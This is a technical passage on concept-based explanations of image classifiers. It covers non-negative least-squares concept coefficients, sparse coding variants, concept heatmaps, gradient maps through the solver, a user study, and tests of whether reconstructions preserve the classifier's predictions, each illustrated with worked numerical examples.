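Slawski and Hein's first theorem assumes the data are a fixed target plus noise. The target needn't lie in the concept cone. The noise entries must be independent and identically distributed, with mean zero and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, up to a constant scale. Under these conditions, the theorem limits how much worse NNLS approximates the target than the best non-negative mixture does. The guarantee weakens slowly as the number of concepts grows, but quickly as the margin shrinks.

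Activations don't fit this description well. A trained network normally gives the same activation every time it processes the same image, so there is no measurement noise. The part of an activation that the bank can't explain comes mostly from other content, such as an object with no concept vector, and this usually affects many entries together. ReLU also makes the deviations lopsided, because an entry at zero can't go any lower. Slawski and Hein point out that noise with a positive mean can be split into a constant and a zero-mean part, but the model must then be able to fit the constant, and a concept bank may not be able to.

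Correlations between residual entries, computed over many held-out crops, would show how far the independence assumption is from the truth. Without such a check, the theorem gives a reason to expect some resistance to noise but no guarantee for a particular image. Even with no assumption about noise, the coefficients of unit-length concepts can't sum to more than ‖a‖/τ₀, because the reconstruction is never longer than the activation.

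### Thresholding and refitting

The direct way to limit an explanation to k concepts is to

minimise ½‖a − Wu‖² over u ≥ 0 with at most k coefficients above zero.

Limiting the number of concepts makes the problem non-convex. A computer can search all 53,130 possible sets of five from 25 concepts, but 15,000 concepts give about 6 × 10¹⁸ sets, which is too many. Most methods therefore approximate the solution.

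The simplest way to use fewer concepts is to solve NNLS and drop the concepts that contribute little. The remaining coefficients then need refitting by NNLS, because they were fitted jointly with the dropped concepts. For the activation (1.5, 2, 0), dropping the second concept of the running pair leaves 20% of the squared length unexplained, and refitting the first concept's coefficient reduces this to 2%.

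Slawski and Hein choose the cut-off from the data. They rank the concepts by coefficient, then fit the first one, the first two, and so on. They end the list at the last addition that improves the fit by more than noise would. Network activations have no natural noise level, so the user has to decide how much improvement justifies adding another concept, such as 1% of the squared length.

### An L1 penalty

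The second approach adds a cost for the total of the coefficients:

minimise ½‖a − Wu‖² + λ(u₁ + … + u_r) over u ≥ 0.

This is the non-negative lasso, and the added term is an L1 penalty. The problem stays convex. A concept now gets a positive weight only if its inner product with the residual, computed without that concept, exceeds λ rather than zero. Projected gradient can solve the problem if each step also subtracts ηλ from every coefficient before setting the negative ones to zero. *SCoCCA* uses a similar step for unseen images but allows negative weights, so it shrinks both positive and negative coefficients towards zero.

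The penalty also shrinks the coefficients of the concepts that stay in. This table compares ways of reducing the explanation of (1.5, 2, 0) to one concept, with both vectors rescaled to length 1:

| Method | Contributions | Unexplained share |
|---|---|---|
| Plain NNLS | (1.41, 1.12) | 0% |
| Thresholding | (1.41, 0) | 20% |
| L1 penalty, λ = 2.18 | (0.30, 0) | 78% |
| Greedy selection, one concept | (2.47, 0) | 2% |
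| Thresholding or L1, then refitting | (2.47, 0) | 2% |

The penalty has to be this large because the vectors are so similar. It lowers both contributions by the same amount, so reducing the tree trunk's contribution to zero also reduces the saw blade's by 1.12.

Rescaling the concept vectors can change which concept has a nonzero coefficient. With the original vectors, λ = 0.5 gives the coefficients (0, 1), or one unit of tree trunk and no saw blade, because longer vectors need smaller coefficients and are therefore penalised less.

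*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) undoes the shrinkage by keeping only the concepts that the penalized fit selects and refitting their coefficients without the penalty. The coefficients must still be non-negative. This refit is part of a method for learning concept banks that agree across training runs.

Choi and colleagues also tested L1 coding with fixed banks on synthetic activations, for which they knew the true coefficients. In one test, a sparse autoencoder had learned a bank of about 3,000 vectors almost correctly. The coefficients from its encoder had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. Solving for the coefficients of each input instead raised this to 0.98 and used slightly fewer concepts. With a poorly learned bank of about 12,000 vectors, the correlation rose only from 0.16 to 0.17, because better coefficients could not make up for the wrong concepts.

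Every coefficient is zero when λ is at least the largest w_jᵀa. For smaller values, no formula links λ to the number of concepts, so choosing it usually takes trial and error. Nadisic and colleagues describe a homotopy algorithm that starts at the largest w_jᵀa and finds each smaller λ at which a concept enters or leaves the explanation. This takes about as much computation as one active-set solution, and the user can then choose from the resulting explanations. If the activations vary in length, λ should be scaled in proportion to each activation's length, or images with longer activations will tend to get more concepts.

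### Greedy selection

Greedy methods fix the number of concepts directly. *A Survey on Compressive Sensing* (2019) gives the steps of non-negative orthogonal matching pursuit:

1. Find the unused concept with the largest positive inner product with the residual.
2. Add it to the selected concepts and refit them all by NNLS.
3. Update the residual and repeat until the list has k concepts or no unused concept has a positive inner product.

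This method resembles the Lawson–Hanson algorithm but stops early, so it may never correct a wrong first choice. In the running example with k = 1, it would keep the tree trunk concept unless the vectors were first rescaled to length 1.

Plain matching pursuit takes less computation because it doesn't refit the earlier coefficients. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) uses it as the encoder of a sparse autoencoder, with a fixed number of steps. No step can increase the error, but according to the paper, training this way may produce duplicate concept vectors.

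A greedy choice that looks best on its own can still be a poor start. Suppose the bank contains

grass = (1, 0, 0), dog = (0, 1, 0), dog on grass = (⅔, ⅔, ⅓),

and the activation is (1, 1, 0). NNLS returns one unit each of grass and dog, an exact fit. Greedy selection starts with dog on grass, which has an inner product of 1.33 with the activation, compared with 1 for the others. With k = 2, it ends with 1.2 units of dog on grass and 0.2 of either grass or dog, leaving 10% of the squared length unexplained.

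The L1 penalty fails on this activation too. For λ up to ⅓, the coefficients for grass, dog and dog on grass are (1 − 3λ, 1 − 3λ, 3λ), so a small penalty increases the number of concepts from two to three. At λ = ⅓ only dog on grass remains, and no positive λ gives just grass and dog. Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues point out that when only one non-negative solution fits exactly, minimising the coefficient sum among exact fits doesn't change the solution. The penalized problem doesn't require an exact fit, so the penalty can still change the solution.

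Slawski and Hein found the same weakness in simulations. They mixed random non-negative vectors with a typical cosine of 0.75, added Gaussian noise, and tested whether each method could identify the true concepts. Greedy selection and the non-negative lasso without thresholding failed in every trial, while NNLS with thresholding often succeeded. When the bank's vectors overlapped only with their neighbours, the two methods that had failed succeeded in some of the easier cases. These results favour thresholding for banks with a lot of overlap, although the simulated noise was much more regular than a real residual.

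For a bank of up to a few tens of concepts, the best set can be found exactly. Nadisic and colleagues describe a search that skips any group of sets that can't have a lower error than the best set found so far. It can also return the lowest error for every k, which shows how much each extra concept reduces the error. For (1.5, 2, 0), the lowest squared errors with zero, one and two concepts are 6.25, 0.125 and 0, so the second concept reduces the error only slightly.

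One method sets a total number of concepts for many inputs together, so some inputs can use more concepts than others. This would suit the 49 locations of an image, since a patch of plain sky needs fewer concepts than a patch showing several objects.

### Sparse codes in practice

In SpLiCE, Bhalla and colleagues wanted the fewest text concepts whose mixture reached a chosen cosine similarity with the image vector, and they approximated this with an L1 penalty. With the penalty weight λ around 0.2 to 0.3, they typically needed 5 to 20 of the 15,000 concepts per image. They cite evidence that people understand explanations best when they contain fewer than 32 concepts.

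The penalty made the reconstructions too short, so Bhalla and colleagues rescaled them to length 1. Rescaling corrects the length but not the ratio between the contributions. For the running pair and the activation (1.5, 2, 0), λ = 1 reduces the contributions from (1.41, 1.12) to (0.90, 0.60), which raises their ratio from 1.26 to 1.49. Refitting the pair without the penalty would restore the original values.

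CLIP can classify an image from its reconstruction by comparing the reconstruction with the text for each class, which shows how much accuracy is lost. With 20 to 35 concepts, accuracy stayed at 96% on the STL10 dataset, but it fell from 90% to 86% on Caltech101 and from 92% to 83% on VOC 2007.

A short list of concepts can also be uninformative or wrong. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, point out that the sparsest explanation of a cat picture could be just the word "cat", and that ordinary sparse coding may select "vehicle" for a cat. Their method restricts the selection to a path through a hierarchy, such as animal, mammal, cat. Its concept vectors are the differences between each category and its parent, so the "cat" vector alone no longer represents the whole path.

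Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *What Does Prompt Learning Change?*, applied SpLiCE to text vectors instead of image vectors. Prompt learning replaces the words around a class name, such as "a photo of a", with trained vectors that don't correspond to any words. Kamiya and colleagues coded the text vector of each class before and after this training, using a fixed bank of 10,000 words. With λ = 0.01, the codes of the trained prompts reached a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the originals but used about 450 words each, which they acknowledge is not a concise explanation.

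On average, only 1.6 of a class's ten highest-ranked words stayed in the top ten after training. For "annual crop land" in a satellite dataset, "defend" and "baseman" replaced "farmland" and "crops". Kamiya and colleagues warn that correlated words can replace one another in the solution with little effect on the reconstruction, so some of the change may come from the coding rather than from a change in the prompt's meaning. Their bank is centred on its own mean, so its margin τ₀ is zero and only the L1 penalty limits the size of the coefficients.

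In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) used a fixed number of concepts instead. Their vision transformer locates the corners of a runway in a picture taken from an approaching aircraft. They learned 512 concept vectors for its 384-dimensional patch activations, then kept the vectors fixed and coded each patch with 8 of them by matching pursuit. The coefficients can be negative, so these are not NNLS solutions.

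The 8 concepts explained over 90% of the variance on a held-out batch. That batch came from a pool containing only the four patches per image that mattered most to the network's prediction, plus one summary vector for the whole image. The figure may not hold for background patches, which make up most of the 12 million that Valentin and colleagues later coded.

A classifier trained to detect whether the runway was in view used only which concepts were active in a summary of the image, not the size of their coefficients. With 34 of the 512 concepts, it scored 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The choice of concepts is especially important here because replacing one vector with a similar one might barely change the reconstruction but would change the classifier's input.

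## Finding where in the image each concept appears

A concept heatmap colours the image separately for each concept to show where that concept appears. A coefficient alone, such as 1.5 on "saw blade", doesn't give this location. One method solves NNLS at every location of the activation grid and draws each concept's coefficients as a picture. The alternative keeps the single set of coefficients for the pooled activation and works out which pixels each coefficient depends on.

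The two methods can give different results even on an image with only two locations. Suppose the left half of an image has activation (3, 0, 1) and the right half has (1, 2, 1), so that their mean is the running activation, (2, 1, 1).

### Solving at every location

NNLS gives the coefficients (1.5, 0) for the left half and (0, 1) for the right. The saw blade map is therefore bright on the left and the tree trunk map on the right, even though the pooled solution, (1.5, 0), gives tree trunk a coefficient of zero.

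Akash et al. and Zhang et al. both make their maps this way. On a 7-by-7 grid, each location corresponds to a 32-by-32-pixel square of a 224-pixel image. A map this coarse can show which end of a chain saw matched a concept, but not the outline of its teeth. An earlier layer has a finer grid but needs its own bank of concept vectors, and Zhang et al. note that lower layers respond more to edges and textures than to high-level concepts.

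Software has to enlarge the map to lay it over the photograph. Smooth interpolation produces soft outlines that seem to follow objects, but this detail isn't in the coefficients. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that the choice of interpolation changes the explanation. Drawing each location as a flat square looks cruder but shows the map's true resolution.

Each location also responds to more than its own square. The pixels that can affect it form its receptive field, which in the last grid of ResNet-50 is larger than the whole 224-pixel image. A bright square over the sky could therefore be partly due to the roof below it. The map is still a reasonable guide, because pixels near the centre of the receptive field usually have the most influence. In *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field*, Kim, Koo and colleagues (2020) enlarge maps with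 a bell-shaped curve to reflect this pattern. That makes the blur more realistic, but it can't recover which pixels mattered in a particular image. For transformers, it is uncertain whether a grid position even describes the matching part of the image, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning*.

A bright region may also have no effect on the prediction. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) studied class activation maps, which are class heatmaps built from the same kind of grid. They trained a network that could not use the lower part of the image, and the maps still had positive scores there. An NNLS map has the same limitation because its coefficients don't depend on the head.

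### What rescaling hides

Akash and colleagues rescale each map to run from 0 to 1 before drawing it. This makes faint maps visible, but a concept whose largest coefficient is 0.01 looks as bright as one whose largest is 1.5.

If the rescaling also subtracts the smallest value, the darkest colour no longer means that the concept is absent. In a photograph of a snowfield, the snow coefficient might range from 1.4 to 1.5. After rescaling, the location with 1.4 gets a value of zero and appears to contain no snow.

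Zhang and colleagues highlight the regions whose rescaled value is above 0.5. With coefficients of 0, 1, 1 and 1, this selects three locations. If one of these coefficients rises from 1 to 3, the equivalent cut-off for the original coefficients rises from 0.5 to 1.5, and the other two locations are no longer highlighted even though their coefficients are still 1. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) lists unstable thresholds based on the maximum as a known cause of poor localisation in class activation maps.

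By default, Fel and colleagues' Xplique library shows only the values above a map's 90th percentile, then clips the extremes. A concept that fills the whole image can therefore appear as a patch covering about a tenth of it, just like a concept that fills only a tenth. The `filter_percentile` setting changes this cutoff.

A better choice for comparing images is one colour scale per concept, running from zero to a high value that the concept reaches in the training images. It also helps to map the unexplained share, which a concept's own map does not show. In the two-location image, the left half has the largest saw blade coefficient, but the bank leaves 55% of that location's squared length unexplained, compared with 17% on the right.

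### Differentiating the pooled coefficient

The second method computes how much each coefficient of the pooled activation would change if a pixel changed slightly. This requires the derivative of an NNLS solution, which is simple as long as the active set stays the same.

Let S be the active set, W_S the matrix of its concept vectors and u_S their coefficients. By the optimality conditions, the residual is perpendicular to every active vector:

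W_Sᵀ(a − W_S u_S) = 0.

If the active vectors are linearly independent, this gives

u_S = (W_SᵀW_S)⁻¹W_Sᵀa.

The matrix multiplying the activation a doesn't depend on a, so the solution is linear in a. Each row of the matrix is the gradient of one active coefficient. The other coefficients stay at zero, so their gradients are zero.

In the running example, only the saw blade is active. The gradient of its coefficient is w₁/‖w₁‖² = (½, ½, 0), and the gradient of the tree trunk's coefficient is (0, 0, 0). Raising the first entry of the activation from 2 to 2.2 raises the saw blade's coefficient from 1.5 to 1.6, while a small change to the third entry changes neither coefficient.

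The chain rule extends this to the pixels. If v is the gradient of the chosen coefficient with respect to the activation g(x), then backpropagating the single number vᵀg(x) to the image x, with v held constant, gives the coefficient's gradient with respect to the pixels. For the saw blade, vᵀg(x) is half the sum of the first two activation entries. Fel and colleagues backpropagate once for each concept, so a bank of 25 concepts needs 25 backward passes through the encoder.

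This gives one number per pixel, so the map looks much sharper than a 7-by-7 grid. But each number measures sensitivity to that pixel rather than the amount of the concept there, and the gradients of large networks are known to be noisy. Many attribution methods, which score pixels by their influence on an output, try to turn such gradients into a more readable map. Fel and colleagues used one called Grad-CAM for their concept maps. It averages the gradient over the grid to get a weight for each activation entry, multiplies the entries at each location by these weights, adds them up, and replaces negative totals with zero.

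For a pooled NNLS coefficient, the Grad-CAM map has a simple form. If the grid has n locations and average pooling follows it directly, the value at a location with activation a_l is

max(0, vᵀa_l / n).

Here vᵀa_l is the coefficient that ordinary least squares would give that location using only the concepts active in the pooled solution. In the two-location image, the saw blade's coefficient is 1.5 on both sides, so Grad-CAM gives each half 0.75. The right half contributes as much to the pooled saw blade coefficient as the left, although its activation fits the tree trunk better. The map correctly divides the pooled coefficient, but a viewer could easily take it as evidence of a saw blade on the right.

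Before Grad-CAM removes negative values, the parts always add up to the pooled coefficient. For the earlier pair of patches, (2, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0), the saw blade parts are 1.5 and −0.5, and the pooled coefficient is 1. Grad-CAM shows only the 1.5, so the viewer can't see that the second patch lowers the coefficient.

### When the active set changes

The linear formula stops being valid when a concept enters or leaves the active set. In the running bank, this happens twice as the second entry of the activation, written t here, increases while the others stay fixed:

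| Activation (2, t, 1) | Coefficients | Gradient of u₁ | Gradient of u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| t from 1 to 2 | ((2 + t)/2, 0) | (½, ½, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| t from 2 to 4 | (4 − t, t − 2) | (2, −1, 0) | (−1, 1, 0) |
| t above 4 | (0, (2 + 2t)/5) | (0, 0, 0) | (0.2, 0.4, 0) |

The coefficients change continuously with t: at t = 2 both formulas give (2, 0), and at t = 4 both give (0, 2). But their gradients jump at these points and can change sign. Raising t increases the saw blade's coefficient until t reaches 2, then reduces it as the tree trunk's coefficient grows. Two almost identical photographs on either side of t = 2 could have nearly equal coefficients and very different gradient maps.

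There is no single gradient at exactly t = 2 or t = 4. In *Task-Driven Dictionary Learning*, Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2010) proved the corresponding result for a fit with penalties on the coefficients. Its solution is differentiable except where the set of non-zero coefficients changes, and these points are too rare to affect an average over training data. Their derivative has the same form as the one above, with a constant added to the diagonal of W_SᵀW_S and zeros for the unused concepts.

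An image is unlikely to fall exactly on a boundary, but it may be close to one. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) gives general conditions under which a small enough change does not alter the active set. For NNLS, the margins from the stability check show how small the change must be.

An unused concept with a positive margin always has an empty gradient map, because any sufficiently small change to the pixels leaves its coefficient at zero. Part of the image can still resemble the concept. In the two-location image, the right half is one unit of tree trunk plus a residual, yet the tree trunk's gradient map is empty.

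One can find what keeps an unused concept out of the explanation by differentiating its inner product with the residual instead of its coefficient. For the tree trunk in the running example, this inner product is (a₂ − a₁)/2, where a₁ and a₂ are the first two activation entries. Its gradient is (−½, ½, 0), so pixels that raise the second entry or lower the first bring the tree trunk closer to entering the explanation.

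### CRAFT's implicit differentiation

CRAFT gets the same derivative without writing down the active-set formula. It uses implicit differentiation, which needs only the final solution and the equations it satisfies. One could instead backpropagate directly through every step of the solver, but that requires a solver written in software that can differentiate it, and memory use grows with the number of steps.

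Write μ_j for the dual variable of concept j, which equals −w_jᵀe. The equations are

Wᵀ(Wu − a) − μ = 0 and u_jμ_j = 0 for every concept.

If the activation changes by a small amount da, the changes du and dμ must keep both equations true:

WᵀW du − dμ = Wᵀda and μ_j du_j + u_j dμ_j = 0.

In the running example, u = (1.5, 0) and μ = (0, 0.5). The second equation becomes 1.5 dμ₁ = 0 for the saw blade and 0.5 du₂ = 0 for the tree trunk, so the tree trunk's coefficient can't change. The first equation then gives 2 du₁ = w₁ᵀda, so the gradient of u₁ with respect to a is again (½, ½, 0).

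If an unused concept's dual variable were also zero, its second equation would be 0 = 0, and the system would no longer determine the derivative. This happens at the same boundary where the gradient jumps.

Blondel, Berthet and colleagues turned this calculation into a general tool, Jaxopt, in *Efficient and Modular Implicit Differentiation* (2021). Fel and colleagues use this tool. The user supplies the equations, and Jaxopt differentiates them automatically. The user can leave out the requirements u ≥ 0 and μ ≥ 0 because small changes don't violate them except at a boundary. Any solver will work if it returns the quantities in the equations.

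For CRAFT, those quantities include the dual variables, which its ADMM solver returns. Fel and colleagues then solve the linear system for the derivative by conjugate gradients, without building the matrix inverse. For a few dozen concepts, the active-set formula is easier to use because its linear system is only as large as the number of active concepts. Blondel and colleagues also describe a version based on the projected gradient update, which needs the coefficients but not the dual variables.

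Fel and colleagues write their system for the full NMF problem, in which the activations determine both U and W. The scale of each concept vector is free in that problem, so the derivative isn't unique. Fixing W for a new image removes this freedom.

### Hiding parts of the image

Some attribution methods don't use gradients. Occlusion covers one region at a time and records how much an output falls, and RISE does something similar with many random masks. To apply either method to a concept, we run the encoder on each altered image, solve NNLS again and record the concept's coefficient. These methods are called black-box because they need only the output, so they work with any solver. Most of the computation is in the encoder, since each NNLS problem is small.

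Because the changes are large, the active set can differ between masked images, which the solver handles automatically. The table compares all three kinds of map for the two-location image, assuming for simplicity that hiding a half sets its activation to zero and leaves the other half unchanged.

| Map | Saw blade, left | Saw blade, right | Tree trunk, left | Tree trunk, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
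| NNLS at each location | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM of the pooled coefficient | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Fall in the pooled coefficient when hidden | 1.5 | 0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |

The −0.5 means that hiding the left half raises the tree trunk's coefficient from 0 to 0.5. Neither of the other maps shows that the left half had kept the tree trunk out of the pooled explanation.

The saw blade's two falls add up to 2.25, more than its coefficient of 1.5, so they aren't shares of the coefficient. In a real network, a grey patch also has its own activation and affects its neighbours. Repeating the test with a blurred patch would help show whether the map depends on the filling.

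For a caption such as "the saw blade is here", solving at each location is the most direct choice. If the explanation reports pooled coefficients, gradients or occlusion describe them better. A quick way to check whether the concept depends on the pixels that an NNLS map highlights is to hide that region and solve again.

### CRAFT's user study

Fel and colleagues tested whether concept explanations help people predict a classifier's decisions. They followed the design of *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), which evaluated ordinary heatmaps with 1,150 online participants.

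Each participant completed three sessions. In each, they studied five images with the classifier's predictions and an explanation, then predicted its output on seven new images. The explanations were hidden during the test so that a method couldn't score well by giving away the answer. Each participant saw only one type of explanation so that they couldn't carry over what they had learned from another.

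The score, called utility, is the participants' average accuracy divided by that of people who trained without explanations. A score of 1 therefore means no benefit. The three tasks were:

- Telling how a classifier separates huskies from wolves, when it relies on the background instead of the animal.
- Working out how a classifier sorts leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart.
- Predicting a classifier's answers on red foxes and kit foxes, including many that it gets wrong.

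One group saw CRAFT's concepts together with the concept maps for each image. Another saw only the concepts, illustrated by example crops.

| Task | CRAFT with maps | CRAFT without maps | Best ordinary heatmap | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 1.53 | 1.38 | 1.34 | 1.15 |
| Leaves | 1.15 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.05 |
| Foxes | 0.87 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

The maps clearly helped with huskies and wolves. Average accuracy was about 94% for people given an explanation with maps, 85% for those given one without maps, and 62% for those given no explanation. Location should matter in this task because participants have to notice that the classifier is using the snow or grass around the animal.

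For leaves, the difference between the groups of 32 and 31 people was only about 1.5 percentage points. Even if the answers were all independent, the standard error would be about 2 points, so the study doesn't show that maps helped. In the last session, the group without maps was more accurate, at 89% against 86%. On the foxes, both groups were right about 52% of the time, little better than guessing between two answers. People who had no explanation were right 60% of the time.

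The baseline and heatmap scores are identical to those of Colin and colleagues, so Fel and colleagues appear to have reused them instead of recruiting new groups. Differences between the two studies' participants could therefore affect the comparison of CRAFT with ordinary heatmaps. They don't affect the comparison of CRAFT with and without maps in the same way, because both scores use the same baseline.

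The study measured how well people predicted the classifier's output, not whether the coefficients or the highlighted regions were correct. A map could highlight the snow and help a participant even if the snow coefficient were twice as large as it should be, or if the solver had split it arbitrarily between two similar concepts. The study also didn't compare Grad-CAM maps with maps made by solving the least-squares problem at each location.

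Colin and colleagues included a control group that saw a heatmap unrelated to the classifier. This group scored 0.95 on huskies and wolves, so simply seeing a heatmap didn't help. A similar control for CRAFT would show people the right concepts with maps computed from altered coefficients. If they did as well as the group with the real maps, the benefit wouldn't depend on accurate coefficients.

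## Checking whether the reconstruction keeps what the model uses

The coefficients and maps describe the reconstruction Wu, but the network makes its prediction from the activation a. If the prediction depends on the part of a that Wu misses, the list of concepts can leave out the reason for the prediction. The size of the residual, a − Wu, measures how much is missing, and running Wu through the head shows whether the prediction stays the same without it.

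### Measuring the residual

The relative error is the length of the residual divided by the length of the activation, ‖a − Wu‖/‖a‖. It equals the square root of the unexplained share, which is 0.5 in the running example. The cosine similarity is the inner product of a and Wu divided by the product of their lengths, which is 0.87 in the same example.

For an exact NNLS solution these numbers carry the same information. The residual is perpendicular to every active concept vector, so it is also perpendicular to their mixture, and by Pythagoras

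‖a‖² = ‖Wu‖² + ‖a − Wu‖².

The squared cosine is therefore 1 minus the unexplained share, or 0.75. This equality fails when a penalty shrinks the coefficients. Halving the saw blade's coefficient to 0.75 leaves the cosine at 0.87 but raises the unexplained share to 44%, so the cosine alone can't detect shrinkage.

Explained variance compares the bank with a cruder guess, the average activation ā of a set of images:

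1 − Σ‖aᵢ − Wuᵢ‖² / Σ‖aᵢ − ā‖².

The explained variance can be far lower than the share of squared length that the bank explains, because activations after ReLU often have a large average. Suppose two images have the activations (2, 3, 0) and (2, 3, 1). The bank from the running example rebuilds the first two entries exactly and the third as 0, so it explains 96% of the total squared length. But the images differ only in the third entry, so both get the same reconstruction. The squared errors add up to 1 and the squared distances from the average add up to 0.5, so the explained variance is 1 − 1/0.5 = −1.

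Some papers report the mean squared error per activation entry instead. That number depends on the scale of the activations, so it can't be compared across networks or layers.

### Comparing the residual with held-out images

No single cut-off on these measures separates good explanations from bad ones in general. In *A Holistic Approach*, Fel and colleagues factorized the activations before the final layer for 10 ImageNet classes. The relative error of NMF was 0.57 for ResNet-50, 0.63 for EfficientNetV2 and 0.75 for MobileNetV2. Squaring these gives unexplained shares of roughly 32%, 40% and 56%. The running example's 25% is a good fit by comparison, but a 10% cut-off would reject it along with all three of these results.

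Comparing a new image's reconstruction error with the errors of held-out images shows whether it fits worse than the images the bank was built for. The network must assign the held-out images to the same class, and NMF must not have trained on them. The bank was fitted to its training images, so their errors are too low to serve as a standard. If the bank came from crops, all the crops of one photograph should go on the same side of the split, since overlapping crops are nearly identical. The held-out activations also need the same form as the new one, with full images compared to full images and single locations to single locations.

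Suppose there are m held-out images and k of them have an unexplained share at least as large as the new image's. Compute

(k + 1)/(m + 1).

If the new image comes from the same source as the held-out images, the chance of a result of 0.05 or less is at most 5%. If 4 of 199 held-out images fit at least as badly as the new one, the result is (4 + 1)/(199 + 1) = 0.025, and the explanation should carry a warning. For a single location, it helps to compare its error with the errors of activations of similar length, because a patch of blank sky may have a short activation and a large relative error without containing anything unusual.

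*From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes the same danger for language models. Its method assigns each activation to one of many local regions, and may assign an activation unlike the training data to the nearest region even if none fits it well. The same thing probably happened in an image model when CRAFT used ski pants to explain the astronaut.

A normal residual is weaker evidence than an abnormal one, because a mistake such as using the wrong layer can improve the fit. With some signed banks, every activation fits perfectly, so comparing residuals is useless.

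Fel and colleagues also measured whether reconstructions resemble real activations, which matters because the head may behave unpredictably on inputs unlike those it was trained on. One score uses the distance from each reconstruction to nearby real activations, and another compares the distribution of all reconstructions with that of all originals. PCA had the lowest relative error on all three networks but the worst distance score. Fel and colleagues point out that it can produce negative values, which ReLU never does. K-means, which replaces each activation with the centre of its cluster, had the best distance score or tied with NMF, but it had the largest relative error.

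The remaining two measures are the stability of the bank and the sparsity of the coefficients. To measure stability, they relearned the bank from different subsets of the data and matched up the concept vectors. The vectors changed least with K-means and most with PCA, and NMF was much closer to K-means. On ResNet-50, NMF set 44% of the coefficients to zero and K-means set 95%. The text defines the sparsity score as the proportion of non-zero coefficients, but the values only make sense as the proportion of zeros. The case for NMF is that it did badly on none of the five measures, though it came first on few.

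### Passing the reconstruction through the head

The softmax function turns the head's class scores, called logits, into probabilities. Comparing h(a) with h(Wu) shows, from the loosest test to the strictest, whether the top class is the same, how far the logits moved, and how far the whole distribution moved.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method, ICE, with the first two measures. Prediction agreement is the share of images whose top class stays the same. Relative logit error is the total absolute change in the logit of the true class, divided by the total absolute value of the original logits. They learned the banks from training images and scored them on test or validation images, so the results apply to new images. PCA preserved the predictions best, NMF was close behind, and clustering was worst. With 30 or more concepts, classifying from the NMF or PCA reconstructions instead of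 the real activations lowered accuracy by 2 to 5%. The test was somewhat lenient because only the top five classes were candidates.

For the whole distribution, the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p_c is the original probability of class c and q_c its probability after reconstruction,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p_c log(p_c/q_c).

The KL divergence is zero when the distributions match and has no upper limit. If the network gives a class 90% and the reconstruction gives it 55%, with one other class taking the rest in both cases, the top class is unchanged but the KL divergence is 0.29. Measured by top-class agreement, this is a success, although the network was confident and the reconstruction is almost evenly split between the two classes.

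### Splitting a logit

Many image networks end in a linear layer, and if the bank describes the activation just before it, each logit can be divided exactly. Let c be the weights of a class and b its bias, a constant added to the logit. Since a = Wu + e,

cᵀa + b = u₁cᵀw₁ + … + u_r cᵀw_r + cᵀe + b.

Each concept contributes its coefficient times cᵀw_j, the amount by which one unit of the concept raises the logit. The residual contributes cᵀe. Several solutions may divide the concept part differently among the concepts, but they all have the same residual term because the reconstruction is unique.

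Suppose class A has weights (1, 0, 2), class B has weights (0, 2, 0), and neither has a bias. For the running activation (2, 1, 1), the split is:

| Part | Class A | Class B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw blade, 1.5 units | 1.5 | 3 | −1.5 |
| Tree trunk, 0 units | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual | 2.5 | −1 | 3.5 |
| Logit | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The residual has a quarter of the activation's squared length but supplies 2.5 of the 4 units of class A's logit, because class A's largest weight is on the third entry, which the bank can't represent. The network gives class A a probability of 88% from the full activation but only 18% from the reconstruction, so its prediction changes to class B. The KL divergence between the two outputs is 1.16.

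The last column is the most useful because the difference between two classes' logits decides which class wins. A percentage of a single logit has little meaning, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Here the concepts favour class B, and the network chose class A only because of the residual, so an explanation that listed "1.5 units of saw blade" as the reason for class A would be wrong.

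The residual term is also worth computing for the held-out images. If it is about the same for all of them, it acts like a second bias, and the concepts still account for the differences between images. If it varies a lot, the bank is missing something the classifier uses to tell the images apart.

The concept terms also serve as importance scores. Fel and colleagues derived what several standard attribution methods compute when the head is linear. Gradient times input and occlusion both give u_j cᵀw_j, and integrated gradients ranks the concepts in the same order. Saliency and SmoothGrad give cᵀw_j alone, so a concept's score doesn't depend on how much of it the image contains. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies, gives zero for every concept because the gradient of a linear function is constant.

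Scores of the form u_j cᵀw_j are provably optimal on a test called C-μFidelity, which removes random groups of concepts and correlates the change in the output with the total importance of the removed group. These scores reach a correlation of 1. But the test starts from the reconstruction, so it doesn't measure the residual's effect. In the running example, the correlation for class A is 1 even though most of the class A logit comes from outside the concept bank.

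### How much a small residual can matter

Two papers seem to disagree about whether a small reconstruction error keeps the prediction from changing much. Akash and colleagues argue that it does, because a small error bounds the change in the logits when the model uses average pooling and its head takes only the pooled activations as input. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, argue that a small error gives no control over predictions. In their conference slides, Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues go further and write that no bound exists.

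For a linear head, a bound does exist. The residual can change a logit by at most

|cᵀe| ≤ ‖c‖ ‖e‖.

For class A this limit is 2.24 × 1.22 = 2.74, close to the actual change of 2.5. The argument also works when NNLS runs at every location, because the average of several residuals is never longer than their root-mean-square length and is often much shorter. For the earlier patches (2, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0), the squared errors average 0.35, but the residuals point in nearly opposite directions, so their average has a squared length of only 0.025.

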